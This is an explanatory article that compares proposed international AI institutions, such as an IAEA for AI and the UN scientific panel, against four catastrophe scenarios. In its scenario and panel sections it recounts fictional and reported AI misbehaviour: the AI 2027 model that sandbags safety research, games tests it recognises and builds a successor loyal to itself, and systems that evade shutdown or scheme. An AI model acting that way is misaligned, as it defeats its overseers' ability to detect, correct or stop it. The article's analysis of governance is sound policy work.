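# What proposed international AI institutions would do, and which AI catastrophes they are designed for

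## What is a function list, and which AI catastrophes could it be written for?

Proposed international AI institutions would assess, regulate, inspect or share advanced AI across national borders. Most would be organisations of states, though some would also give seats to companies and researchers. France and Canada proposed an early one in 2018, a panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals in *International AI Institutions*, a literature survey from the Institute for Law & AI.

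The bodies in that survey differ a great deal. The Global AI Observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and would publish an annual report on the state of AI. The International Agency for Artificial Intelligence would inspect sites and use mechanisms built into computer chips to verify what the chips are doing. If AI quietly took over the running of companies and ministries over fifteen years, annual reports could document the change, but an inspector in a data centre where everyone follows the rules would find no violations to report. If a developer lost control of a powerful system, an on-site inspector might catch it, but the next annual report could be months away.

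Most proposals do not specify which catastrophe the institution is designed for, so readers have to infer it from the wording and from how the institution would operate.

### Functions, models and lists

The Institute for Law & AI survey groups institutions into seven general clusters, which it calls "models". One model, for example, covers all the institutions that build scientific consensus. A model's "function" is its purpose or role. An "AI proposal" is a particular body that somebody wants to create.

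In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities first list eight functions that someone may have to perform internationally, such as setting safety standards. They then group these functions into four institutional models, and concede that other groupings are possible. Starting with functions is more useful for comparing proposals than starting with models, because a model's name may not show what the body would do. An "IAEA for AI", for example, might inspect data centres, help poorer countries get access to AI, or both.

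A function, then, is a task that an international body would carry out. An institutional model is a type of body that groups related functions, usually on the pattern of an existing organisation. A function list is the set of functions that one published proposal assigns to one or more bodies. Five existing organisations turn up again and again as patterns:

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) convenes scientists to assess climate research, and its reports inform governments without prescribing policy.
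- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert civil material to weapons, and also helps states use nuclear energy.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel and checks whether states adopt and enforce them.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does the same for rules against money laundering.
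- CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory in which states pool money and scientists for particle physics.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It judges that nuclear models appear dominant, especially in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that even a poorly fitting precedent can be useful, because we learn something from finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

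An AI institution modeled on an existing one tends to be suited to the disaster that the original was built to prevent. IAEA safeguards make sense if the dangerous actor is a state, the danger leaves physical traces, and some time passes between the first trace and the bomb. A proposal that applies these safeguards to AI relies on the same assumptions, whether or not its text mentions them. They hold for only some AI catastrophes.

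### Four scenarios

A scenario explains how AI leads to catastrophe, including who or what acts, how fast, and what people could observe beforehand. Four scenarios cover most of the catastrophes the proposals might address.

**Misuse** means deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm. Ho and colleagues point to systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology, and to code-writing systems that could produce cyberweapons. *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a more specific case. An outside evaluator takes a model a week from release, trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government in the story believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,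 would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

The attackers here are people, and once they have a capable model, their preparations could take weeks or months, mostly out of sight. Testers can see the model's capability in advance, however. The attackers will not change their behaviour because an international body asks them to, so the burden of prevention falls on developers, who would have to test their models, guard the weights and block dangerous requests. It also falls on governments that let careless developers operate.

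**Fast takeover** means that AI systems gain decisive power over humans within days to months, with little usable warning. Most of *AI 2027* is about this. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up AI research. In March 2027, its systems surpass the best human programmers at the coding side of that research. Nine months later, in December, an AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task in the version of the story where the race continues.

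The story is useful here because it includes warnings. In September an older system, Agent-3, which tests the newest one, Agent-4, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if they had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging deception and AI takeover as topics. The human safety researchers learn of this and circulate a memo arguing for concern. But the probes also produce false alarms, every anomaly could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. To prevent this, a few dozen people in one company and one government would have had to act differently on ambiguous evidence, and the rival would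 have had to give them time to do so.

The dates in *AI 2027* deserve less weight than the order of events. According to a November 2025 note on its site, 2027 was the most likely single year at publication, and the medians were somewhat later. The forecasters estimate that AI would take a year to go from competent research engineer to better than humans at everything, but they think it plausible that this could happen about five times slower or faster. An international body would face a very different problem if it took five years than if it took ten weeks.

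**Gradual loss of control** means that human influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks over years as AI replaces human participation, with no single decisive event. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thinks things will probably not go wrong through the stereotyped sudden takeover, and he describes a slower alternative. He observes that machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly. It is easier to lower reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. As firms and public offices hand more work to systems that optimise such measures, the measures improve but stop reflecting what people cared about. For instance, a police force gets fewer complaints because its systems suppress them and hide its failures.

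For a while people notice and patch the measures. Then the patching itself becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and they automate that too. Christiano doubts that there would be any discrete moment at which people agree that things have gone off the rails, since for some time they really would be getting richer. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he explained why a late correction fails. Once society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be against a rollback. (Later writers discuss much the same process as "gradual disempowerment".)

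Everyone who delegates to AI contributes to the catastrophe in this scenario, though no one intends harm. The visible signs are mostly good statistics, and preventing the catastrophe would require a very large number of firms, voters and states to change course at about the same time. Christiano expects a state that slows down alone to fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's essay blurs the boundary with fast takeover. Training may produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. When enough of society depends on automation, a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover. The collapse would be sudden, even though the dependence had built up over years. Smaller disasters might happen first, such as an automated company stealing money and disappearing.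 But Christiano adds that a society good at preventing small failures may never have a medium-sized one that alarms it enough to act.

**Multipolar conflict** means catastrophe from rivalry or harmful interaction among several states, developers or AI systems, none of which dominates. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes two countries that build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals and set them to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a variant, human officers decide to retaliate because the malfunction misinforms them, and the war again kills everyone.

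The two variants illustrate what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. In his longer story, the Production Web, companies that automate their management outcompete those that do not, trade more and more with one another, and finally use up resources that humans need to live. The story ends the same way whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. The Production Web is a gradual loss of control caused by rivalry, and a function that addresses only the loss of control or only the rivalry will leave the other in place.

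The catastrophe could therefore take anywhere from perhaps minutes, in the automated war, to years. The rivalry is visible long before, as in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which opens with a four-way race in early 2027. The event that turns rivalry into catastrophe is much harder to foresee. On Critch's account, correcting or shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough to stop the process, so several parties would have to change their behaviour together.

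### What the word "accident" covers

Function lists rarely use this vocabulary. Ho and colleagues refer to "misuse and accidents", and they trace both to system characteristics such as dangerous capabilities and "unreliability/misalignment". That last phrase groups unreliability with misalignment, although they are very different problems.

Both unreliable AI systems and systems that do their jobs very well can cause accidents, in the sense that nobody intended them. When an unreliable program misreads medical scans or shuts down part of a power grid, people notice and engineers fix the fault. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* does its job very well, and it can tell tests from real work because the tests are shorter and simpler. It behaves well in the tests, so an inspector checking for reliability would rate it highly, and each high rating would be a reason to give it more responsibility.

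The single category still has some merit. Better training methods and better tests help with both problems, and Christiano sees no clean line between a system whose measure of success has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the measure at all. Grouping the problems together may do little harm in a research programme, but it matters a lot for an institution. A shared database of incidents is a good remedy for malfunctions, because engineers can learn from one to prevent the next, but a poor remedy for a takeover that succeeds on the first attempt.

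The label "accident" can also hide causes outside the machine. Critch accepts that the automated war counts as an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But a malfunctioning sensor kills everyone only where two countries have already threatened to annihilate each other, and a technical standard for sensors does not address those threats.

### The coverage test

The coverage test applied to every function list from here on was devised for this reference, not taken from the proposals. It consists of four questions about a function: what triggers it, how fast it can take effect, whose behaviour it changes, and what the people who run it must be able to observe. A function covers a scenario if the answers show that it could change the outcome before the outcome becomes irreversible.

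The speed of a proposed body depends on both how long states take to set it up and how fast it can then act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, states founded the IAEA in 1957, adopted an early safeguards document in 1961, gave the agency its leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and strengthened its verification powers in 1997. That process took forty years, while the OpenBrain story takes nine months. The test favors the proposals here because it assumes that states have already set up the body as described, and measures only how fast it could then work.

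Each function gets one of three grades for each scenario. "Named" means that the proposal's text connects the function with the scenario and the function could plausibly make a difference to it. "Could serve" means that the text is silent or vague, but the four answers fit. "Does not reach" means that, even if the text names the scenario, the function would come too late, act on the wrong people, or depend on seeing something that nobody could see.

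### One function, worked through

"Monitor compliance" is a good function to try first because it appears simple. Ho and colleagues define it as auditing or evaluating, and issuing certificates or licences, to ensure that people follow international standards and agreements. In the weakest form of monitoring, states report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. FATF and ICAO go further, checking whether a jurisdiction has adopted the right rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. In the strongest form, inspectors would detect and visit large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA visits nuclear sites. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it will be to get states to agree to it.

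The trigger for monitoring is a rule that states have agreed on, together with a report, audit or inspection that could reveal a breach. Stronger monitoring can detect a breach sooner. A self-report arrives at its deadline, while an inspector with standing access might notice a breach within days. Monitoring changes the behaviour of states and, through them, of developers. Inspectors would mainly need to observe computing power. Ho and colleagues note that advanced AI currently depends on so much of it that large projects may be easy to track, and that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine a training run closely without exposing a state's secrets.

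For misuse, the grade is "named". Ho and colleagues give this function to a body meant to manage global risks of misuse and accident, although their table of functions and objectives marks monitoring only as a "maybe" for safe development and use. Inspectors could check that developers everywhere test for dangerous capabilities and keep their weights secure, but they could not detect a terrorist with a stolen copy. Inspection would also become less effective over time, because the same paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, the computing cost of training a model that needs an enormous data centre today would fall to a hundredth in four years, and the number of places to inspect would grow accordingly.

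Fast takeover is rated "could serve", and only for the strong form. The text mentions accidents and misalignment but does not describe a takeover. Self-reports and periodic audits of national law would be too slow for a nine-month sequence. A resident inspectorate might be fast enough if it could examine models in use inside the company. That condition can easily fail, as it does in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders. It therefore complies with the agreement while the British government knows nothing about the internal systems that matter. Even inspectors with full access would have seen the same ambiguous evidence as OpenBrain's safety team. They would have needed a rule, written before anyone saw the evidence, that treats such evidence as grounds for withholding a licence.

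"Monitor compliance" gets the grade "does not reach" for gradual loss of control, because no one in Christiano's slow story has to break a rule. Compliance is also the kind of easily measured target that causes the trouble in his story, so more monitoring could produce more systems that have learned to look compliant. Critch tells one version of the Production Web in which governments do demand regular, detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, those countries' economies boom, and the strict countries follow or lose significance. An international standard limiting how much authority people may hand to AI would give inspectors something to check and, if every country joined, would remove the lax countries' advantage. But that standard would be a new rule, which the "monitor compliance" function does not provide.

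Monitoring is most clearly designed for multipolar conflict. Ho and colleagues introduce it for cases where states have an incentive to undercut each other's commitments, and their table gives it a plain "yes" under managing geopolitical risk factors. A government that can verify its rival's restraint has less reason to race, so the grade for rivalry between states is "named". In the automated war, inspectors can do nothing once the false alarm has sounded. Monitoring could help only beforehand, if a treaty banned automatic retaliation and let inspectors check that both sides complied, which would mean opening military command systems to foreigners. States are already reluctant to join agreements of this kind because they fear exposing secrets, and negotiators have often failed to agree on any verification, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. Such inspectors also don't look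 for harmful interaction among AI systems that run lawfully in thousands of ordinary data centres.

A function can fit a scenario that its authors did not have in mind. Inspecting data centres might help against a takeover, but this paper brings it up in a passage about states that undercut one another. It is just as easy to miss a scenario that the authors did have in mind. Someone who mainly fears a takeover may write "accident" because diplomats will sign a text that uses that word, and readers usually can't tell from the text. "Could serve" is therefore a judgement about how a function would work, not about what its authors feared.

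## Which functions do the published designs name?

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues published a list of eight functions for international AI institutions, including monitoring compliance. Later that year, the Institute for Law & AI survey sorted 49 proposals into seven models. Researchers still rely on both inventories. Natorski (2025) uses them in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to describe what scholars have proposed, though with 47 proposals instead of 49.

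### Eight functions and four objectives

In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for Google DeepMind's website, Ho (2023) asks which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions they require, and finally which organisations could best perform those functions. The full paper answers the second and third questions in much more detail than the first.

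Four of the eight functions concern science and technology. An international body could conduct or support safety research, meaning research on ways to reduce misuse and accidents that stem from the characteristics of AI systems. It could build consensus on opportunities and risks. It could also develop frontier AI, or distribute access to it, including the education and infrastructure countries need to use it. The other four functions concern rules. The body could set safety norms and standards, help states implement them, monitor compliance, and control inputs by managing or monitoring the models, compute, data and other ingredients of potentially dangerous technologies.

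Ho and colleagues then ask which of four objectives each function would serve. The first is to spread beneficial technology to societies that could not build it themselves. The second is to harmonise regulation, because inconsistent national rules could slow down development and discourage exports. The third is safe development and use. The fourth is to manage "geopolitical risk factors", chiefly the temptation for states to regulate too little because AI promises them such large advantages. In simplified form, their table looks like this:

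| Function | Spread beneficial technology | Harmonise regulation | Ensure safe development and use | Manage geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
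| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Of the 32 marks, nine are Yes, eight are Maybe and fifteen are No. The column for safe development and use is the only one without a No. It has three Yeses and five Maybes, so the authors think every function might make AI safer but are confident about only three.

Safety research gets a single Maybe and no stronger mark. The authors don't define their marks, but the text suggests that they are judging whether international action would help, not whether the work is worth doing. They expect technical progress on reliability and misuse to be a priority, but they doubt that an international project is the best way to achieve it. Safety researchers may need to work close to the companies that build frontier systems, and those companies may not want to open their models to outsiders. Controlling inputs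 gets a Maybe for a different reason. The authors would consider such controls in the longer term if cheaper training put dangerous systems within reach of many people, but they warn of significant trade-offs because the same inputs have so many harmless uses.

In the geopolitical column, only monitoring and input control get a Yes. Controlling inputs could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and make monitoring technically easier. Developing and distributing frontier AI each get a Maybe, based on the more speculative idea that states might accept rules in exchange for access to the technology.

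Some of the Nos in that column are hard to accept, because setting standards and building consensus would help to manage rivalry, at least indirectly. Inspectors can only check compliance with an existing standard, and the paper suggests that broad agreement about the risks may help persuade states to join. The column presumably marks only direct effects. It is also narrower than its title suggests. The paper discusses weak regulation and the instability that a race could cause, but none of the eight functions deals with a crisis between states that has already begun.

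The column for safe development and use is the hardest to connect with particular catastrophes, because the risks the paper names are mainly misuse and accidents. The paper does mention "misused or misaligned AI systems" when suggesting that a shared frontier model could help defend against them. Extinction appears only in a footnote, as an example of a question on which experts disagree. The footnote cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk and a *Nature* editorial against talking about doomsday. A Yes for setting standards could therefore refer to a rule requiring developers to test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, or to a rule that would have stopped OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, from continuing to use a system it suspected of sabotage. The first rule is much closer to the paper's examples.

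### Seven models from 49 proposals

The Institute for Law & AI survey starts instead with other people's proposals. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to international AI governance, ranging from relying on the foreign effects of domestic laws to inventing new kinds of institution. Their survey mainly covers one of the five, creating new institutions modeled on past or existing ones. Across the seven models, they give 35 familiar precedents and 24 that writers on AI had rarely explored.

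The table below matches the eight functions to the seven models. This mapping follows from the two papers' definitions, though neither paper contains it, and some matches are only partial.

| Model | What it is for | Matching functions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Give policymakers and the public a shared account of an issue, without recommending a response | Build consensus |
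| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response, and set informal norms | Set standards (in part) |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national policies and standards, and help states apply them | Set standards; support implementation; monitor compliance (in part) |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology | Monitor compliance; control inputs |
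| Stabilisation and emergency response | Keep a new technology or an emergency from damaging social stability and international peace | None |
| International joint research | Pool states' efforts to solve a common problem or reach a common goal | Safety research; develop frontier AI |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring a technology to those who lack it, on conditions if it could be dangerous | Distribute access; develop frontier AI (in part) |

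The survey's models closely match Ho and colleagues' functions for science, standards and access, but match less closely for political agreement. The survey's model for political agreement includes forums where states negotiate compromises, such as the annual conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention. Ho and colleagues have one function for helping experts agree on the risks and another for setting norms, but none for the negotiation between those two steps.

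The Institute for Law & AI survey also includes proposals for much stronger enforcement than Ho and colleagues describe. The strongest powers in their second family of functions, "international rulemaking and enforcement", are to refuse a licence and to restrict inputs. They mention import restrictions against uncertified countries only as a way to get states to join. In the survey, Nindler proposes an enforcement agency for safe AI research that could, in extreme cases, be backed by force under the UN Security Council's powers. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy want a "global watchdog agency" that could intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The power to physically stop a project might matter a great deal in a fast takeover, but the list of eight functions does not include it.

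Stabilisation and emergency response has no counterpart in Ho and colleagues' proposals. The survey includes three tasks under this model: finding and reducing weaknesses that could turn an incident into a wider failure, giving early warning and coordinating the response, and steadying relations between states to keep them from stumbling into military conflict. Ho and colleagues come near the second task in a few places. In one footnote, they include "accident-response" among the deployment protocols that safety researchers could study. In another, they suggest that developers should monitor systems after release so that they can respond to unforeseen risks. They also imagine that an international partnership could use its own AI to identify misuse or failures of deployed systems. But they don't give any international body the job of coordinating governments during an emergency.

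### Why enforcement dominates the survey

Maas and Villalobos call enforcement proposals "particularly widespread and prevalent" and describe more than a dozen. They found relatively few proposals for stabilisation and emergency response, and describe only two under that heading. One is a Global Foresight Observatory that would help governments prepare for the effects of new technology. The other is a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators to keep rapid AI progress from upsetting relations between states.

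The popularity of the nuclear analogy probably explains part of the difference. Hatz finds that nuclear models feature prominently in proposals on safety standards, compliance, safeguards and verification. People who start from the IAEA naturally think of inspectors. But the IAEA also has an emergency procedure, under a 1986 convention that requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident. The Institute for Law & AI survey mentions this procedure as a promising example that nobody had yet drawn on for AI.

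Three proposals that the survey describes under enforcement also include emergency functions. Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would draw up safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, and give early notification of emergencies. Gutierrez proposes an initiative that could issue alerts about dangerous AI systems, modeled on Interpol's red notices. The third proposal, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, would try to prevent accidental escalation between states. Counting functions instead of proposals would therefore show more emergency response than the survey's seven headings suggest, though probably still much less than inspection.

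A count also gives every proposal the same weight. The enforcement section includes an authority proposed by OpenAI's leaders, a treaty proposed by a group of former heads of state, an agency proposed by the campaign group PauseAI, and a chip registry that its author discusses only briefly. Many of these proposals are versions of an IAEA for AI, so their number shows how popular that idea was in 2023, but it is little evidence of whether the idea is good or whether states would accept it. Maas and Villalobos conclude that most proposals are vague about the specific attributes an institution would need.

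Political support is also a poor guide. The panel that France and Canada proposed in 2018 led to the Global Partnership on AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the partnership had not achieved an authoritative role and was unlikely to do so soon. One reason was that members must endorse the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which limits how many states can join.

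The survey concentrates on new institutions, so it also misses some functions that people would rather give to existing ones. Maas and Villalobos say that many proposals for political consensus-building would put AI on the agenda of the G20 or of existing standards bodies. The small number of new institutions proposed for consensus-building is therefore weak evidence of a lack of interest in it. The same could be true of emergency response, if people expect existing UN agencies to take it on.

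Ho and colleagues, for their part, describe their list as non-exhaustive. They may have left out emergency response without ever deciding against it.

### Inventories since 2023

No later publication seems to have repeated the survey's count on the same scale, and in 2025 Hatz still referred readers to the survey for a review of proposed institutions. Newer lists and designs still rely heavily on monitoring and verification, but they include emergency response more often.

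The Carnegie Endowment paper reduces the proposed functions to four. Three are familiar: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulation, and sharing benefits. Monitoring becomes part of standard-setting. The fourth is collective security, which means deterring and responding to destabilising uses of AI by states and others, and preparing for any existential risks from AGI. Eight months earlier, Ho and colleagues had left response and existential risk to footnotes. "Collective security" is a very broad label, though. An attack by terrorists, an attack by a state and a takeover by AI would need different responses from different people, and a list that groups them together still needs details of who would do what.

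The same paper predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and no authority above them all, and rejects the search for a single institution. In a regime complex, every function could be assigned to a body and still fail, because an alert from one body would not oblige another to act.

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) compare nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models, and ask which of them need international action. Four factors count in favour: harm that crosses borders, companies that might move to countries with laxer rules, countries that lack the capacity to govern AI themselves, and the need for national rules to work together. Only the first is directly about harm, and none is about how fast a catastrophe would happen or whether anyone could reverse it. The framework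 can help decide where states should cooperate on AI, but it doesn't show which catastrophe their cooperation would prevent.

Among the individual designs, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close to the 2023 pattern. (The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share benefits, and states would build it up in five phases:

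1. National AI safety institutes evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models during 2025.
2. The institutes set up structures for sharing information and for joint testing and research.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to develop common safeguards.
4. Monitors compare what companies publish with independent findings, and try out remote monitoring.
5. Auditors visit data centres and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

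Each phase makes it easier to detect a breach of the rules. None of them prepares governments for an emergency.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this design and two others that depend on verification. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would use caps on computation, licences and chip registries. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional safety treaty whose members would verify one another's compliance. The 2026 paper groups these with the four models from Ho and colleagues and argues that all of them need technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governance, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. The lack of these mechanisms is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on inspection, but the argument is too sweeping when applied to Ho and colleagues, because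 a commission of experts can assess risks without them. If the paper is right about the hardware, the most popular function in the 2023 survey is also one of the least ready.

Emergency response gets more attention in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), whose writing group came mainly from Chinese research institutes. The report says the world lacks an agile and coordinated mechanism for responding to AI risks. It looks to the IAEA for lessons on emergency response and inspection, and discusses the World Health Organization's binding rules for reporting epidemics and tracing them across borders. It also takes dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization, a function that Ho and colleagues do not list. Maas and Villalobos do not make it one of their seven models, though some ideas they describe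 under other models include a court or an arbitration board. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends emergency back-channels between decision-makers.

China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization came too late to be included in either of the 2023 inventories. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares it with fourteen other AI governance instruments and institutions, and concludes that AI governance is acquiring a second centre of gravity. A list of functions cannot show this division. If China and the United States ended up in separate organisations, both organisations could set standards and employ inspectors without either country being able to check what the other was doing. Monitoring would be most useful for managing rivalry in that situation.

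The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, keeps a database of existing initiatives called *Global Governance of AI*. It sorts them under seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The database is not an independent check on the survey, because it draws on the survey for its categories and Villalobos leads the institute's work on multilateral governance. It lists no initiatives for compliance mechanisms or emergency response. By this count, neither the many proposals for international enforcement nor the few for handling emergencies have so far produced a working institution.

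The Future of Life Institute also gives two examples of the emergencies it has in mind, both cases of misuse: cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, and malicious people using AI to help them make weapons of mass destruction. The institute includes loss of control in its general list of AI risks, but not among its examples for emergency response, where it could only fall under "other scenarios".

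## Which scenario does a scientific assessment body serve?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a standing scientific panel on AI. Consensus-building is therefore one of the few functions on the published lists that a new international body already performs, so readers can compare the designers' hopes with what such a body writes.

An assessment body can help prevent a catastrophe only if it changes what governments believe and those governments then act in time. It cannot stop a training run or fine a company itself.

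### From evidence to agreement

In a scientific assessment body, experts collect the research on a risk and judge what it supports and where they still disagree. In theory, governments accept this account as fair, stop arguing about the facts, and find it easier to regulate at home or negotiate a common rule, and the rule changes what developers do. In the Institute for Law & AI survey, Maas and Villalobos describe the aim as common knowledge among states, meaning that each government knows the evidence and knows that the others have seen it. This matters to a government that would restrain its own companies only if it expected its rivals to do the same.

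Ho and colleagues add a reason specific to AI. Some of its dangers may require international action before they materialise, and governments can hardly prepare when experts don't even have a widely accepted account of where AI development could lead.

The IPCC shows how much work it takes to get governments to accept a scientific account. By Ho and colleagues' count, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote its latest assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved every line cannot easily dismiss the report later. But the process typically takes five to seven years, and critics accuse the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

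### Three designs

Ho and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI that closely resembles the IPCC. Governments would set it up, and experts would assess questions such as which dangerous capabilities advanced systems might have and how to manage them. Because there is relatively little research on advanced AI to assess, the commission might also hold workshops, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework. Ho and colleagues call the objective worthwhile in most circumstances, but they suspect that a commission with broad political representation may fail to build a scientific consensus, and they suggest that nimbler, less official advisory panels might do better.

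Kemp, Cihon and colleagues proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the panel would measure and forecast progress in AI, publish a structural assessment every three years, and address urgent questions in quick special reports.

The Global AI Observatory would do the most. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, give it six activities:

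- keep a standardised global database of AI incidents;
- keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, ideally with rules that let outsiders examine the models;
- pool data on spending, location and uses of AI;
- run working groups on areas such as labour markets, education, media and healthcare;
- offer governments policy options and model laws;
- publish an annual report, with predictions about technologies likely to go live in the next two to three years.

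Much of this work would produce new evidence, whereas the IPCC reviews what others have published. Mulgan and colleagues complain that companies deliberately keep much of the important work secret, and they suggest whistleblowing methods like the US government's generous incentives for employees who report wrongdoing. The model laws are hard to reconcile with their wish to focus on facts and leave governments to decide what should be done.

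Neither Ho and colleagues nor Mulgan and colleagues describe an AI takeover. Mulgan and colleagues mention engineered pathogens and an arms race, and they think "wild claims of existential risk" have distracted politicians. But they also base their case on the claim that no country will benefit from out-of-control AI, just as none benefits from out-of-control pathogens. They seem to have been thinking mainly of misuse and rivalry, though their claim about out-of-control AI would also fit a takeover.

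### What the existing bodies have published

The UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A UN advisory body recommended such a panel in 2024, and the General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, 79/325, on 26 August 2025, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The open call drew more than 2,600 applications, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors in 2023.

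The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it is not allowed to address military uses of AI. It first met in March 2026 and took only about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release of 1 July (2026).

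The panel's members had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a line. Pouget and colleagues had instead recommended that the UN run a slow, broad process in which scientists and governments write together, while independent scientists elsewhere publish a faster annual report on advanced AI. They feared that a purely scientific UN panel could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Under the actual arrangement, governments encounter the findings at a separate UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva in July, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

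The panel treats loss of control as a serious risk that grows significantly as people give AI agents more independence. Agents are systems that plan and act towards goals, often with little supervision. Current oversight lacks robust ways to catch a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, schemes to pursue its own, or recognises that it is in a test. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make control harder. Much of this resembles the early chapters of *AI 2027*, but the panel gives no date or probability for a loss of control and does not describe how it would happen.

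These warnings take up a small part of a report that also covers crop forecasts, maths tutoring in Türkiye and medical translation into Tigrinya. Readers have taken different messages from it. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, led with the warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. The panel wrote, more narrowly, that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead highlights the report's evidence on human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Both accounts are fair. A report this broad can be widely accepted and still leave governments without a shared view of any particular risk.

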